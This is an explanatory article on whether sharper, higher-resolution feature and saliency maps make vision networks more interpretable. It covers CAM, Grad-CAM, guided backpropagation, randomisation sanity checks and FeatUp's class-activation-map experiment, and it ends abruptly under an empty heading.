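# Do higher-resolution feature maps make vision models more interpretable, and how can the claim be tested?

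## Feature maps, saliency maps and the claim about resolution

A vision network is a neural network that computes an output from an image, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Each score results from millions of multiplications, which people can't read as reasons, so researchers draw saliency maps, pictures that score each location in the image by its supposed importance for the output. With such a map, a person can try to check whether a network labels a photograph "wolf" because of the animal or something else in the frame. Many of these maps are blurry because they come from a coarse internal grid of perhaps 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 positions. Newer methods produce much sharper maps, and the papers introducing them present this sharpness as a better explanation. *FeatUp* (2024) holds that finer features let one study a network's behaviour in much greater detail, and *JAFAR*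 (2025) calls its own maps "noticeably sharper and more accurate" than those of competing methods. Accuracy is much harder to establish than sharpness, which anyone can see, and it depends on what the map is supposed to be accurate about.

### How an image becomes a coarse grid

An image of 224 by 224 pixels is a grid of 50,176 positions with three numbers (red, green, blue) at each. A convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, transforms this grid with filters. A filter is a small block of learned weights, often 3 positions wide and 3 high. The network lays it over one part of the grid, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Then it shifts the filter and repeats. The sums form a new grid, and each filter contributes one channel to it, so a layer with 64 filters yields 64 numbers at every position. The whole grid of number vectors that a layer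 computes is a feature map. One position in it is a cell, and the number of cells is the map's resolution. (Some papers use "feature map" for a single channel.)

Resolution falls because of the stride, which *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) defines as the interval at which the network applies its filters. A filter with a stride of 1 visits every position, while one with a stride of 2 skips every other position in both directions, producing a grid with a quarter as many cells. ResNet-50, a standard network that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), uses a stride of 2 five times, shrinking the side of the grid from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and then 7. Each of the 49 cells in the last grid corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

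Whenever the side of the grid is halved, He and colleagues double the number of filters, which keeps the computing time per layer constant. The final map of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels for each of its 49 cells, or about 100,000 numbers, compared with about 150,000 in the image. The network thus gives up spatial detail for a longer description of each cell. This suits classification, since the label "dog" does not depend on which pixel the dog's ear occupies. The network then discards position altogether by averaging each channel over the 49 cells, an operation called global average pooling, and a final layer turns the 2,048 averages into class scores.

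A vision transformer reduces resolution once, at the start. The model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches, in a 14 by 14 grid. The model turns each patch into one vector, called a token, and adds a code for its position. A token is the transformer's version of a cell, and the number of tokens stays the same through all later layers.

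The patches stay large because smaller ones require much more computation. In each layer, the transformer compares every token with every other (self-attention), which for 196 tokens means about 38,000 comparisons. Patches of 8 pixels would quadruple the tokens and multiply the comparisons by sixteen. With single pixels as tokens, the count would reach 2.5 billion. Horikawa, Toida and colleagues (2026) note in *AnchorUp* that DINOv3, CLIP, SigLIP 2 and RADIO, which much current work uses for visual features, still produce grids 14 or 16 times coarser than the image.

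### From feature map to saliency map

The simplest way to make a saliency map from a feature map is the class activation map, or CAM. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, observed that when a network ends in global average pooling and one final layer, its class score splits exactly into contributions from single cells. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the number in channel $k$ at cell $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$ in the final layer. The map is

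$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c \, f_k(x,y)$$

and the sum of $M_c$ over all cells is the class score. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum and leave out the constant term. An average only divides everything by the number of cells.)

Suppose a grid of 2 by 2 cells has two channels. Channel 1 responds to fur and channel 2 to leaves, and the final layer gives them weights of 2 and −1 for the class "dog".

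| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | CAM value for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 2·3 − 1·0 = 6 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 2·1 − 1·1 = 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 2·0 − 1·2 = −2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 2·0 − 1·1 = −1 |

The four values add up to 4. The network gets the same result by summing each channel first: each sums to 4, and 2·4 − 1·4 = 4. The map therefore breaks down the score by location, with most of the evidence for "dog" in the top left. But on a 224-pixel image, the top-left cell covers 112 by 112 pixels, and the map doesn't show where the fur is within that area.

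CAM requires a particular kind of network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, lifted the restriction by replacing the final layer's weights with gradients. A gradient here is the rate at which the class score $y^c$ changes when one slightly changes a single number $A_{ij}^k$ in the feature map, where $k$ is the channel and $i,j$ the cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradients of each channel over all $Z$ cells and uses the averages as weights:

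$$\alpha_k^c = \Big(\sum_{i,j} \partial y^c / \partial A_{ij}^k\Big) / Z, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, leaving only evidence for the class. In the example, with average pooling, every gradient in channel 1 is 2/4 and every gradient in channel 2 is −1/4. The Grad-CAM values are then 1.5, 0.25, 0 and 0, which is the CAM divided by four with its negative cells set to zero. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove that Grad-CAM and CAM agree in this way for every network of the CAM type, though they can differ in other networks.

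The result has one value for each cell of the feature map. To lay it over the photograph, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge it by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel an average of the four nearest cell values, weighted by distance. The pixel in the middle of the example image is equally far from all four cells, so it gets (1.5 + 0.25 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.44. A smooth heat map of 50,176 pixels may therefore be computed from only 196 values, or 49.

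Stretching also assumes that a cell's value describes the pixels underneath it. Draelos and Carin accept this because convolutional networks usually preserve spatial arrangement. But in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) see no guarantee of it for transformers or, strictly speaking, for ResNets, whose cells also respond to pixels outside the block beneath them. The exact breakdown of class scores behind CAM also does not carry over to the transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, because it computes those scores from one extra token that belongs to no patch.

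### Faithful and plausible

A saliency map can be judged on two separate qualities, plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a more concrete standard for images, which is that the map should pick out all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

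A deliberately flawed classifier shows how faithfulness and plausibility can diverge. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. Suppose it labels a husky in snow "wolf". A map that highlights the snow is faithful but implausible, because a viewer expects the evidence for "wolf" to lie on the animal. A map that highlights the husky's muzzle and ears would be plausible but unfaithful, and would hide the fault by making the classifier seem sound and its mistake understandable. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case,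 for instance when a judge takes a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a fully faithful explanation would be the whole model, which nobody could understand. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise argue that every explanation loses something, so a yes-or-no standard is useless in practice. Coarseness alone therefore doesn't disqualify a map, and the test is whether a finer map of the same network is more faithful.

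### Three claims in one

The claim that a finer map explains a network better can mean that the map locates objects better (the localisation claim), shows more accurately what the network relies on (the faithfulness claim), or helps people understand the network or predict its behaviour (the usefulness claim). Each claim needs different evidence.

Researchers test the localisation claim by comparing the map with boxes or outlines that people have drawn. In the pointing game, for example, a map scores a hit when its highest point falls on the marked object. Zhou and colleagues found early support for the claim. They removed layers from a network called GoogLeNet so that its last grid had 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7, and drew a box around the largest bright region of each map. With five guesses per image, the localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although the altered network was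 slightly worse at classification. They attributed the original's higher error to its coarser grid, which is reasonable, but they had also added a new layer and trained the network further, so the maps they compared came from two different networks.

A localisation score has a deeper limitation as evidence about explanation. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that its calculation uses the image and the human label, but not the network. If a network relies on the background, as the wolf classifier does, a map that finds the object more precisely is a worse account of the network, and a map with a perfect localisation score would fail to explain it.

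Testing the faithfulness claim requires an intervention. One can remove the highlighted parts of the image and measure the change in the output, replace the network's learned weights with random ones and see whether the map changes, or train the network on a cue chosen in advance. In an early test of the first kind, Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the class score changed, and correlated those changes with the map's values. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the stretched map by a second map with pixel-level detail, reached 0.261, so the added detail barely changed the agreement. However, the masking patches were coarse, so the test may have missed a real gain at a smaller scale.

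Testing the usefulness claim requires people to use the map for a task. Of 27 graduate students shown the wolf classifier's predictions, 12 named snow as a possible cue before seeing the explanations and 25 did afterward. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports a study in which 65 graduate students rated maps on whether they gave sufficient information and whether they inspired trust in the classification. These ratings are weaker evidence because they measure plausibility and don't show whether any of the students could have predicted the network's next answer.

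A map can also be useful without high resolution. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses and saw from its Grad-CAM maps that it relied on faces and hairstyles. Most of the doctors in the training images were men, and nearly all the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the images by gender, accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82% to 90%. Grad-CAM's grid for that type of network has 14 by 14 cells, which was evidently enough to tell a face from a stethoscope.

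An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show how the model works. They conclude that neither human judgement of an explanation, nor human labels, nor users' performance can measure faithfulness. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) likewise warn that a plausible-looking map is no evidence of faithfulness, and they put their own maps through removal and randomisation tests.

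### Ways to get a finer map

Methods for finer maps differ in where they get the extra detail. Interpolation, which takes the least computation, stretches the features or the finished map. It works with any network, but it blurs and ignores what is in the picture. Image-guided upsampling uses the full-resolution photograph to spread the coarse features over the pixels, so that edges in the map follow edges in the photograph. Grad-CAM can also be computed at an earlier layer, where ResNet-50 still has 14, 28 or 56 cells to a side, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps become much less specific to the class there. A larger input also produces more cells: with 16-pixel patches, a 448-pixel image gives 28 by 28. According to *NAF* (2025), however, this makes most of the large general-purpose networks perform worse, and the computation grows with the square of the resolution. A related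 approach, used by *FeatUp*, runs the network repeatedly on slightly shifted, flipped or cropped copies of one image and combines the coarse maps. Another method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each input pixel, which gives a value for every pixel without using the grid. Draelos and Carin say the result typically resembles white noise, too scattered to distinguish one class from another. Guided backpropagation, a modified way of computing these gradients, produces crisp outlines instead.

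## Guided backpropagation: sharp maps that barely change when the network is randomised

Guided backpropagation assigns a value to every pixel, and its map for a photograph of a bird resembles a clean line drawing of the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers hardly changes the map. This happens because guided backpropagation makes a small change to the way gradients travel back through the network.

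### One changed rule

A plain gradient map, like those in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Backpropagation computes these gradients one layer at a time, starting at the score and using the gradients for each layer's outputs to calculate those for its inputs.

Many convolutional networks apply a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, after each filter. Let $y$ be the number entering a ReLU and $R$ the gradient arriving there from the layer above. If $y$ is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the gradient passes back unchanged too. If $y$ is negative, a small change to $y$ leaves the output at zero, so the gradient becomes zero.

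Deconvnet, a method by Zeiler and Fergus, ignores $y$ and blocks negative gradients instead. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed in 2014, combines the two masks, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. The value $T$ that it passes to the layer below is

$$T = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } y > 0 \text{ and } R > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

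Four ReLU units show how the rules differ:

| Input $y$ | Arriving gradient $R$ | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second unit is active and has a negative gradient, so raising its value would lower the class score. Guided backpropagation removes this evidence against the class by setting negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass. The values that reach the pixels are therefore no longer the rates at which the score changes with each pixel.

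### Why the outlines are crisp

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) works out what deleting negative gradients does in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The argument works even for a patch of two pixels, one bright and one dark, written as the vector (1, 0). Suppose three filters respond to it: (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). All three point roughly the same way as the patch, because the ReLU outputs zero for any filter that points the other way.

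Backpropagation computes pixel values by multiplying each filter by the gradient arriving at it and adding the results. In a random network, those gradients are negative about as often as positive. If they are −1, 1 and −1, the plain gradient is (−1, 1.4), which looks nothing like the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the negative gradients and gives (0.7, 0.7), which points partly in the patch's direction. With hundreds of filters, it adds many such vectors. The parts perpendicular to the patch cancel, so the sum is roughly proportional to the patch. This happens at every position, so the full map reproduces the photograph.

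Nie and colleagues prove that, in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, the guided map approximates the input image, whichever class it is computed for. The plain gradient map of the same network approximates random noise. The number of filters required depends on the size of each filter, and convolutional filters are small. For 3 by 3 filters on a colour image, on the order of a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1.

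In their experiments, an untrained convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable tabby cat. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, each taking in the whole image, produced only noise. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller image, it did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The sharpness therefore comes from the small filters and the changed backpropagation rule, and requires no training.

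Training does alter the map. The first filters of a trained network respond mainly to edges, so flat areas drop out and the outlines remain. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. In VGG-16, a standard classifier, they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected layers that turn features into class scores, and the guided map stayed almost the same.

Guided maps also depend little on the class they are meant to explain. Across 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, guided maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far less than plain gradient maps did. Nie and colleagues then altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby" (a tall fur hat). The plain gradient map changed greatly but the guided map hardly changed, so the guided map could not help explain the network's mistake.

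### The randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a test for any method. They computed a map from a trained network, replaced learned weights with random ones, computed the map again for the same image and measured how similar the two maps were. In the cascading version, they randomised the layer nearest the output, then the next one as well, and so on back to the first layer. In the single-layer version, they randomised one layer and left the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

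Their main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 stages. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

They used four similarity measures. Two were rank correlations, which compare how the maps rank pixels by importance; one kept the signs of the values and the other ignored them. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth compared the directions of edges in each part of the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 images, and all four scores were close to zero.

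| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of cascading randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Rate of change of the score at each pixel | Map changes: pass |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the last feature map's channels | Map changes: pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient without its negative parts | Almost no change: fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost no change: fail |
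| Gradient times input | Gradient multiplied by the image | Looks similar, but the signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged over faded copies of the image, then multiplied by the image | Looks similar, but the signs change |

Visual inspection can be misleading for integrated gradients and gradient times input. Both methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the bird shows through whatever the gradient is, and it remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high when the signs of the values were ignored. When the signs were kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

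Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test less clearly than the table suggests. Randomising Inception v3 changed its Grad-CAM maps about as little, measured by SSIM, as it changed the maps from the two guided methods, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as sensitive to the weights overall. SSIM may be a poor measure for such smooth maps, because large areas of them have little pattern to compare.

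A second test randomised the training labels instead of the weights. Networks trained this way could only memorise, and they reproduced over 95% of the shuffled training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Plain gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into more separate pieces. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. A viewer could easily have mistaken them for explanations from a network that had learned to recognise digits.

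Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The guided backpropagation maps from the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have used the maps to check which bones the trained network relied on.

The comparison most relevant to resolution is between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's coarse map passes the randomisation test, but multiplying it by pixel-level detail makes it fail. Similarly, in Selvaraju and colleagues' masking experiment, the same detail barely improved the map's agreement with actual changes in the score. Most of that detail appears to come from the photograph.

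### The edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image. It uses no training or network, so it can't explain any network's decision. Yet when Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for the same photographs, it looked strikingly similar to the guided backpropagation maps. They warn of confirmation bias: the edges of a bird coincide with what a viewer expects a bird classifier to use, so the viewer mistakes them for an explanation.

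They also show how a convolutional network can produce edges without having learned to. Take a network that applies one filter of 3 by 3 weights $w$ to a grey image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them all up into a single output $l$. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $x_{ij}$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

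where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes and so does the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may hold for networks with many layers.

Other methods share this problem with guided backpropagation. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested methods that replace the gradient with a custom relevance score, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Deep Taylor Decomposition. All of them failed except DeepLIFT. In several of these methods, going back through a layer means multiplying by a matrix without negative entries. A long chain of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into a multiple of one fixed pattern. The map then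 has the same shape whichever class the backward pass starts from.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can decide the result of the randomisation test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and the map of a random network may highlight it too. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sound.

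They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network. In the first, they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In the second, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. In the third, they joined two ImageNet photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed all three tests. For the joined photographs, the random network's map highlighted both halves, while the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso.

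This refutes the idea that guided maps never depend on what a network has learned. However, the evidence is a set of example maps, and it concerns which object the map marks. A coarse map could also pick out the espresso. The claim about resolution depends on whether the fine lines within the cup come from the network or from the photograph, and the experiment doesn't settle that.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between removal tests and randomisation tests. They ran a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, blurring each map's 30 highest-scoring regions and recording how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, whereas randomisation tests rank it below all three.

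They trace the conflict partly to SSIM. Its formula contains the covariance of the maps before and after randomisation, which is close to zero for unrelated noise, so a method that returns pure noise gets an almost perfect score on the test. Plain gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so the test overrates them.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay similar under some randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it. In ResNets, skip connections carry features around a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer may barely alter the class scores. Large activations also tend to stay influential after randomisation. Suppose one group of channels has values at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. By their theorem, if the next layer's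 weights are random, there is at most about a 3% chance that the large group contributes positively and the small group contributes even more.

This argument explains why a map may stay similar while the lower layers are intact. It is a weaker defence of guided backpropagation once every layer is random, as in the X-ray comparison. The removal test also doesn't settle whether the fine detail is faithful. Binder and colleagues ranked regions of 8 or 15 pixels a side by their average score, so lines one pixel wide affected the ranking only through that average. Blurring also destroys edges and texture, so a plain edge detector might have done well, but their comparison did not include one.

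*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied four saliency methods to three networks that find objects in photographs, and found that the results depended more on the network than on the method. Guided backpropagation changes only how gradients pass through ReLUs, and one of the networks, EfficientDet-D0, has none, so there it behaved like the plain gradient. In another, Faster R-CNN, randomisation produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM scores, even though the pattern shifted across the image. The study used only 15 images.

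### Repairs and current practice

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised tests. One of them, the smooth version, averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. Gradient-based methods then did worse, while guided backpropagation's scores barely changed. For VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explains only part of the differences.

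The efficient version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map after randomisation, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's values, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over their range. If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, $q$ is 0.25. On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient. But entropy doesn't depend on where the values are in the image, so $q$ would be zero if randomisation moved every bright pixel from the dog to the lawn and kept the same values.

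Hedström and colleagues found that all the methods they tested changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so every method passes if any change counts. This conflicts less with the 2018 result than it seems to, because the guided map changes but keeps its outlines. Nie and colleagues had already found that the map from a random VGG-16 reproduces every detail of the photograph, while the map from a trained one drops much of the background. Hedström and colleagues also checked how consistently the tests behave under small and large disturbances. In each of 16 settings, one of the revised tests did better than the original, but the highest score was 0.74 out of 1.

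In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extend the image-recovery result to LRP and two other methods, requiring only that the random weights average zero and favour no direction. In their view, such maps display the information from the image that the network uses and do not score the importance of pixels, so it is unsurprising that randomising the weights barely changes them. They suggest feeding a map back into the network to see how it influences the decision. This gives guided maps a possible use, but it gives up the interpretation that made them attractive, that a bright pixel mattered for the class.

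Researchers still compare maps from trained and random networks. Zheng and colleagues show the two sets side by side, and Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) combine a randomisation test with removal tests. Hedström and colleagues have added both of their versions of the test to Quantus, an open-source library for evaluating explanations. They and Binder and colleagues advise keeping the signs of the values, scaling maps by the typical size of their values instead of the extremes, and randomising the whole network or starting from the lowest layer. Binder and colleagues would use the result only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

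### What a pass is worth

The critics accept the principle behind the test. Only the weights distinguish a trained network from an untrained one of the same design, so a map that doesn't depend on them can't show what the network has learned. Mucsányi and colleagues describe passing the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet.

Passing the randomisation test is far from sufficient to show that a map explains the network. A map drawn by a random number generator seeded with the network's weights would pass perfectly even though it explains nothing, because changing a single weight would change the whole picture.

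A fine map can pass the randomisation test because its coarse pattern depends on the network's weights, even if its added detail does not. In image-guided upsampling, for instance, randomising the network may move the bright areas and so lower the similarity score, even if every edge in the map still follows the photograph. Testing the claim about resolution therefore requires comparing the fine map with the coarse one it came from and checking whether the added detail changes with the weights.

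## FeatUp: upsampled features and the evidence that they explain better

The best-known statement of the claim comes from *FeatUp*, which introduces a method of the same name for upsampling the features of any vision network. According to the paper, class activation maps (CAMs) "cannot resolve small objects" because the features beneath them are too coarse, and upsampled features give "stronger and more precise explanations". The MIT News announcement, *New algorithm unlocks high-resolution insights for computer vision*, gives the example of a lung cancer detector. Applying FeatUp before drawing the CAM could show where the network places the tumour in 16 to 32 times more detail.

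Those factors match the width in pixels of a feature-map cell in common networks. They describe how fine the new grid is but don't measure its accuracy. The tumour example is hypothetical, since the paper's experiments use everyday photographs. The paper's evidence about explanations is a single CAM experiment on 2,000 of those photographs.

### Recovering detail from shifted copies

Moving a photograph by a few pixels changes which pixels fall into each cell of the feature map, and FeatUp uses the resulting differences to infer finer features. Suppose a network's coarse features were averages of neighbouring pairs in the finer row 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4. The coarse row would be 0, 2, 4, and its middle value could come from 0 and 4, 4 and 0, or 2 and 2. After a shift by one position, the second and third values average 0 and the fourth and fifth average 4, which suggests that the change lies exactly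 in the middle. These five averages still don't determine the six values, because adding 1 to every other value and subtracting 1 from the rest would leave the averages unchanged. A preference for smooth rows then selects a row close to the original.

FeatUp does the same with whole feature maps. It pads, zooms and flips the image slightly, runs the unchanged network on each copy, and searches for one fine map that reproduces all the coarse ones. The loss, which measures how badly a candidate fails at this, is

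$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left[\frac{1}{2s^2}\,\big\lVert f(t(x)) - \sigma_{\downarrow}(t(F_{hr}))\big\rVert_2^2 + \log s\right]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $t$ is a transformation from the set $T$, $f$ is the network, $F_{hr}$ is the fine map, and $\sigma_{\downarrow}$ is a learned downsampler that reduces the fine map to the coarse grid. The squared term compares the network's actual features for the transformed image with the fine map after the same transformation and downsampling.

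$s$ is a learned estimate of uncertainty at each location. A large $s$ reduces the penalty for a mismatch, while the $\log s$ term penalizes large values so that $s$ doesn't grow everywhere. FeatUp can therefore discount features that no fine map reproduces, such as stray transformer tokens that change position from one copy to the next. The paper suggests that these tokens may have another role in the network, such as collecting information about the whole image. Discounting them makes the maps cleaner but could make them less faithful if the classifier relies on those tokens.

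The simpler of FeatUp's two downsamplers is a blur with learned weights. The other adapts the blur to the content:

$$\sigma_{\downarrow}(F_{hr})_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w \odot \mathrm{Conv}(F_{hr}[\Omega_{ij}]) + b\big)\cdot F_{hr}[\Omega_{ij}]$$

Here $\Omega_{ij}$ is the patch of fine features that corresponds to coarse cell $(i,j)$. The convolution gives each feature in the patch a salience value, and all patches share the parameters $w$ and $b$. The softmax then turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. This allows a small but important object to dominate its cell, as it can in a real transformer.

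FeatUp assumes that a network's coarse features are blurred versions of finer ones. "We imagine that some high-resolution features exist," Mark Hamilton, one of the lead authors, told MIT News. The network never computes these finer features, and more than one fine map can fit the same coarse features.

### Two upsamplers

FeatUp has two variants. The joint bilateral variant learns one upsampling procedure from many images and then handles a new image in a single pass. It computes each fine feature as a weighted average of its neighbours:

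$$\hat F(p) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q\in\Omega} u(p,q)\,v(G_p,G_q)\,F(q)$$

Here $p$ is a position in the fine map, $q$ is a position in the 3 by 3 neighbourhood $\Omega$ around it, $F$ is the coarse map, $G$ is the guide image, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. The spatial weight $u$ is larger for positions near $p$. The range weight $v$ is larger for positions whose pixels resemble the one at $p$, and a small network learns how to measure that resemblance.

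If a pixel on a dog's ear lies halfway between a dog feature with the value 6 and a grass feature with the value 0, bilinear interpolation weights the two equally and gives 3. If the weights also depend on resemblance, they might be 0.9 and 0.1 for the ear pixel, which gives 5.4, and the reverse for a grass pixel beside it, which gives 0.6. The feature map then has an edge where the photograph has one. FeatUp repeats this operation until a 14 by 14 grid becomes 224 by 224.

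The implicit variant trains a separate three-layer network for every image, which takes about 2,000 steps. The network takes a pixel's position and colour and outputs the feature for that pixel. The coarse features influence it only through the loss. A penalty on abrupt changes, the total variation term, suppresses noise. This variant gives the crisper maps, but the training makes it slow. Both variants take fine detail from the photograph as well as from the network.

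### The class activation map experiment

The researchers used ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, and left its weights unchanged. They took the largest value of each channel across the grid (max-pooling) and applied a linear classifier to the results. They then upsampled the features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 cells and computed CAMs from them. They chose the 2,000 test photographs at random from the ImageNet validation images that the network classified correctly.

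Two metrics measure how the network's confidence changes when only the highlighted part of an image is left intact. Average drop is the average percentage of confidence lost, so lower is better. Average increase is the percentage of images for which confidence rises, so higher is better.

| Source of the features | Average drop | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14 by 14 grid | 10.69 | 4.81 |
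| Larger input image | 13.66 | 3.95 |
| Deep image prior | 10.57 | 5.16 |
| Bilinear interpolation | 10.24 | 4.91 |
| FeatUp, joint bilateral | 9.83 | 5.24 |
| FeatUp, implicit | 8.84 | 5.60 |

Both variants did better than every alternative in the paper's comparison, but the original grid is a weak baseline because people usually stretch a CAM before looking at it. Bilinear stretching alone lowers the average drop by 0.45 points, which is about half of the joint bilateral variant's 0.86 and a quarter of the implicit variant's 1.85. The two variants therefore lower it by 0.41 and 1.40 points more than bilinear stretching does.

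The differences in average increase are smaller still. The implicit variant beats the original grid by about 16 of the 2,000 images, and the joint bilateral variant beats it by about 9. The paper gives no margins of error, but a percentage near 5 from a random sample of 2,000 has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Testing all methods on the same images would make the differences more reliable than this standard error suggests, but the published figures don't show by how much.

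Other rows are also evidence against a simple link between resolution and explanation. Enlarging the input image makes the network compute a map with more cells, but these maps have the worst scores in the table, probably because most networks perform worse on larger inputs. *FeatUp* reports that deep image prior, a technique for sharpening pictures, produces artefacts and "blob" patterns when applied to features. Yet the technique's average increase of 5.16 is close to the joint bilateral variant's 5.24.

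The smoothness penalty has an even larger effect. Without it, the implicit variant's average increase falls from 5.60 to 5.00, which removes three quarters of its gain over the original grid. The penalty appears to matter less when measured by average drop, which worsens only from 8.84 to 9.10.

### What the two metrics reward

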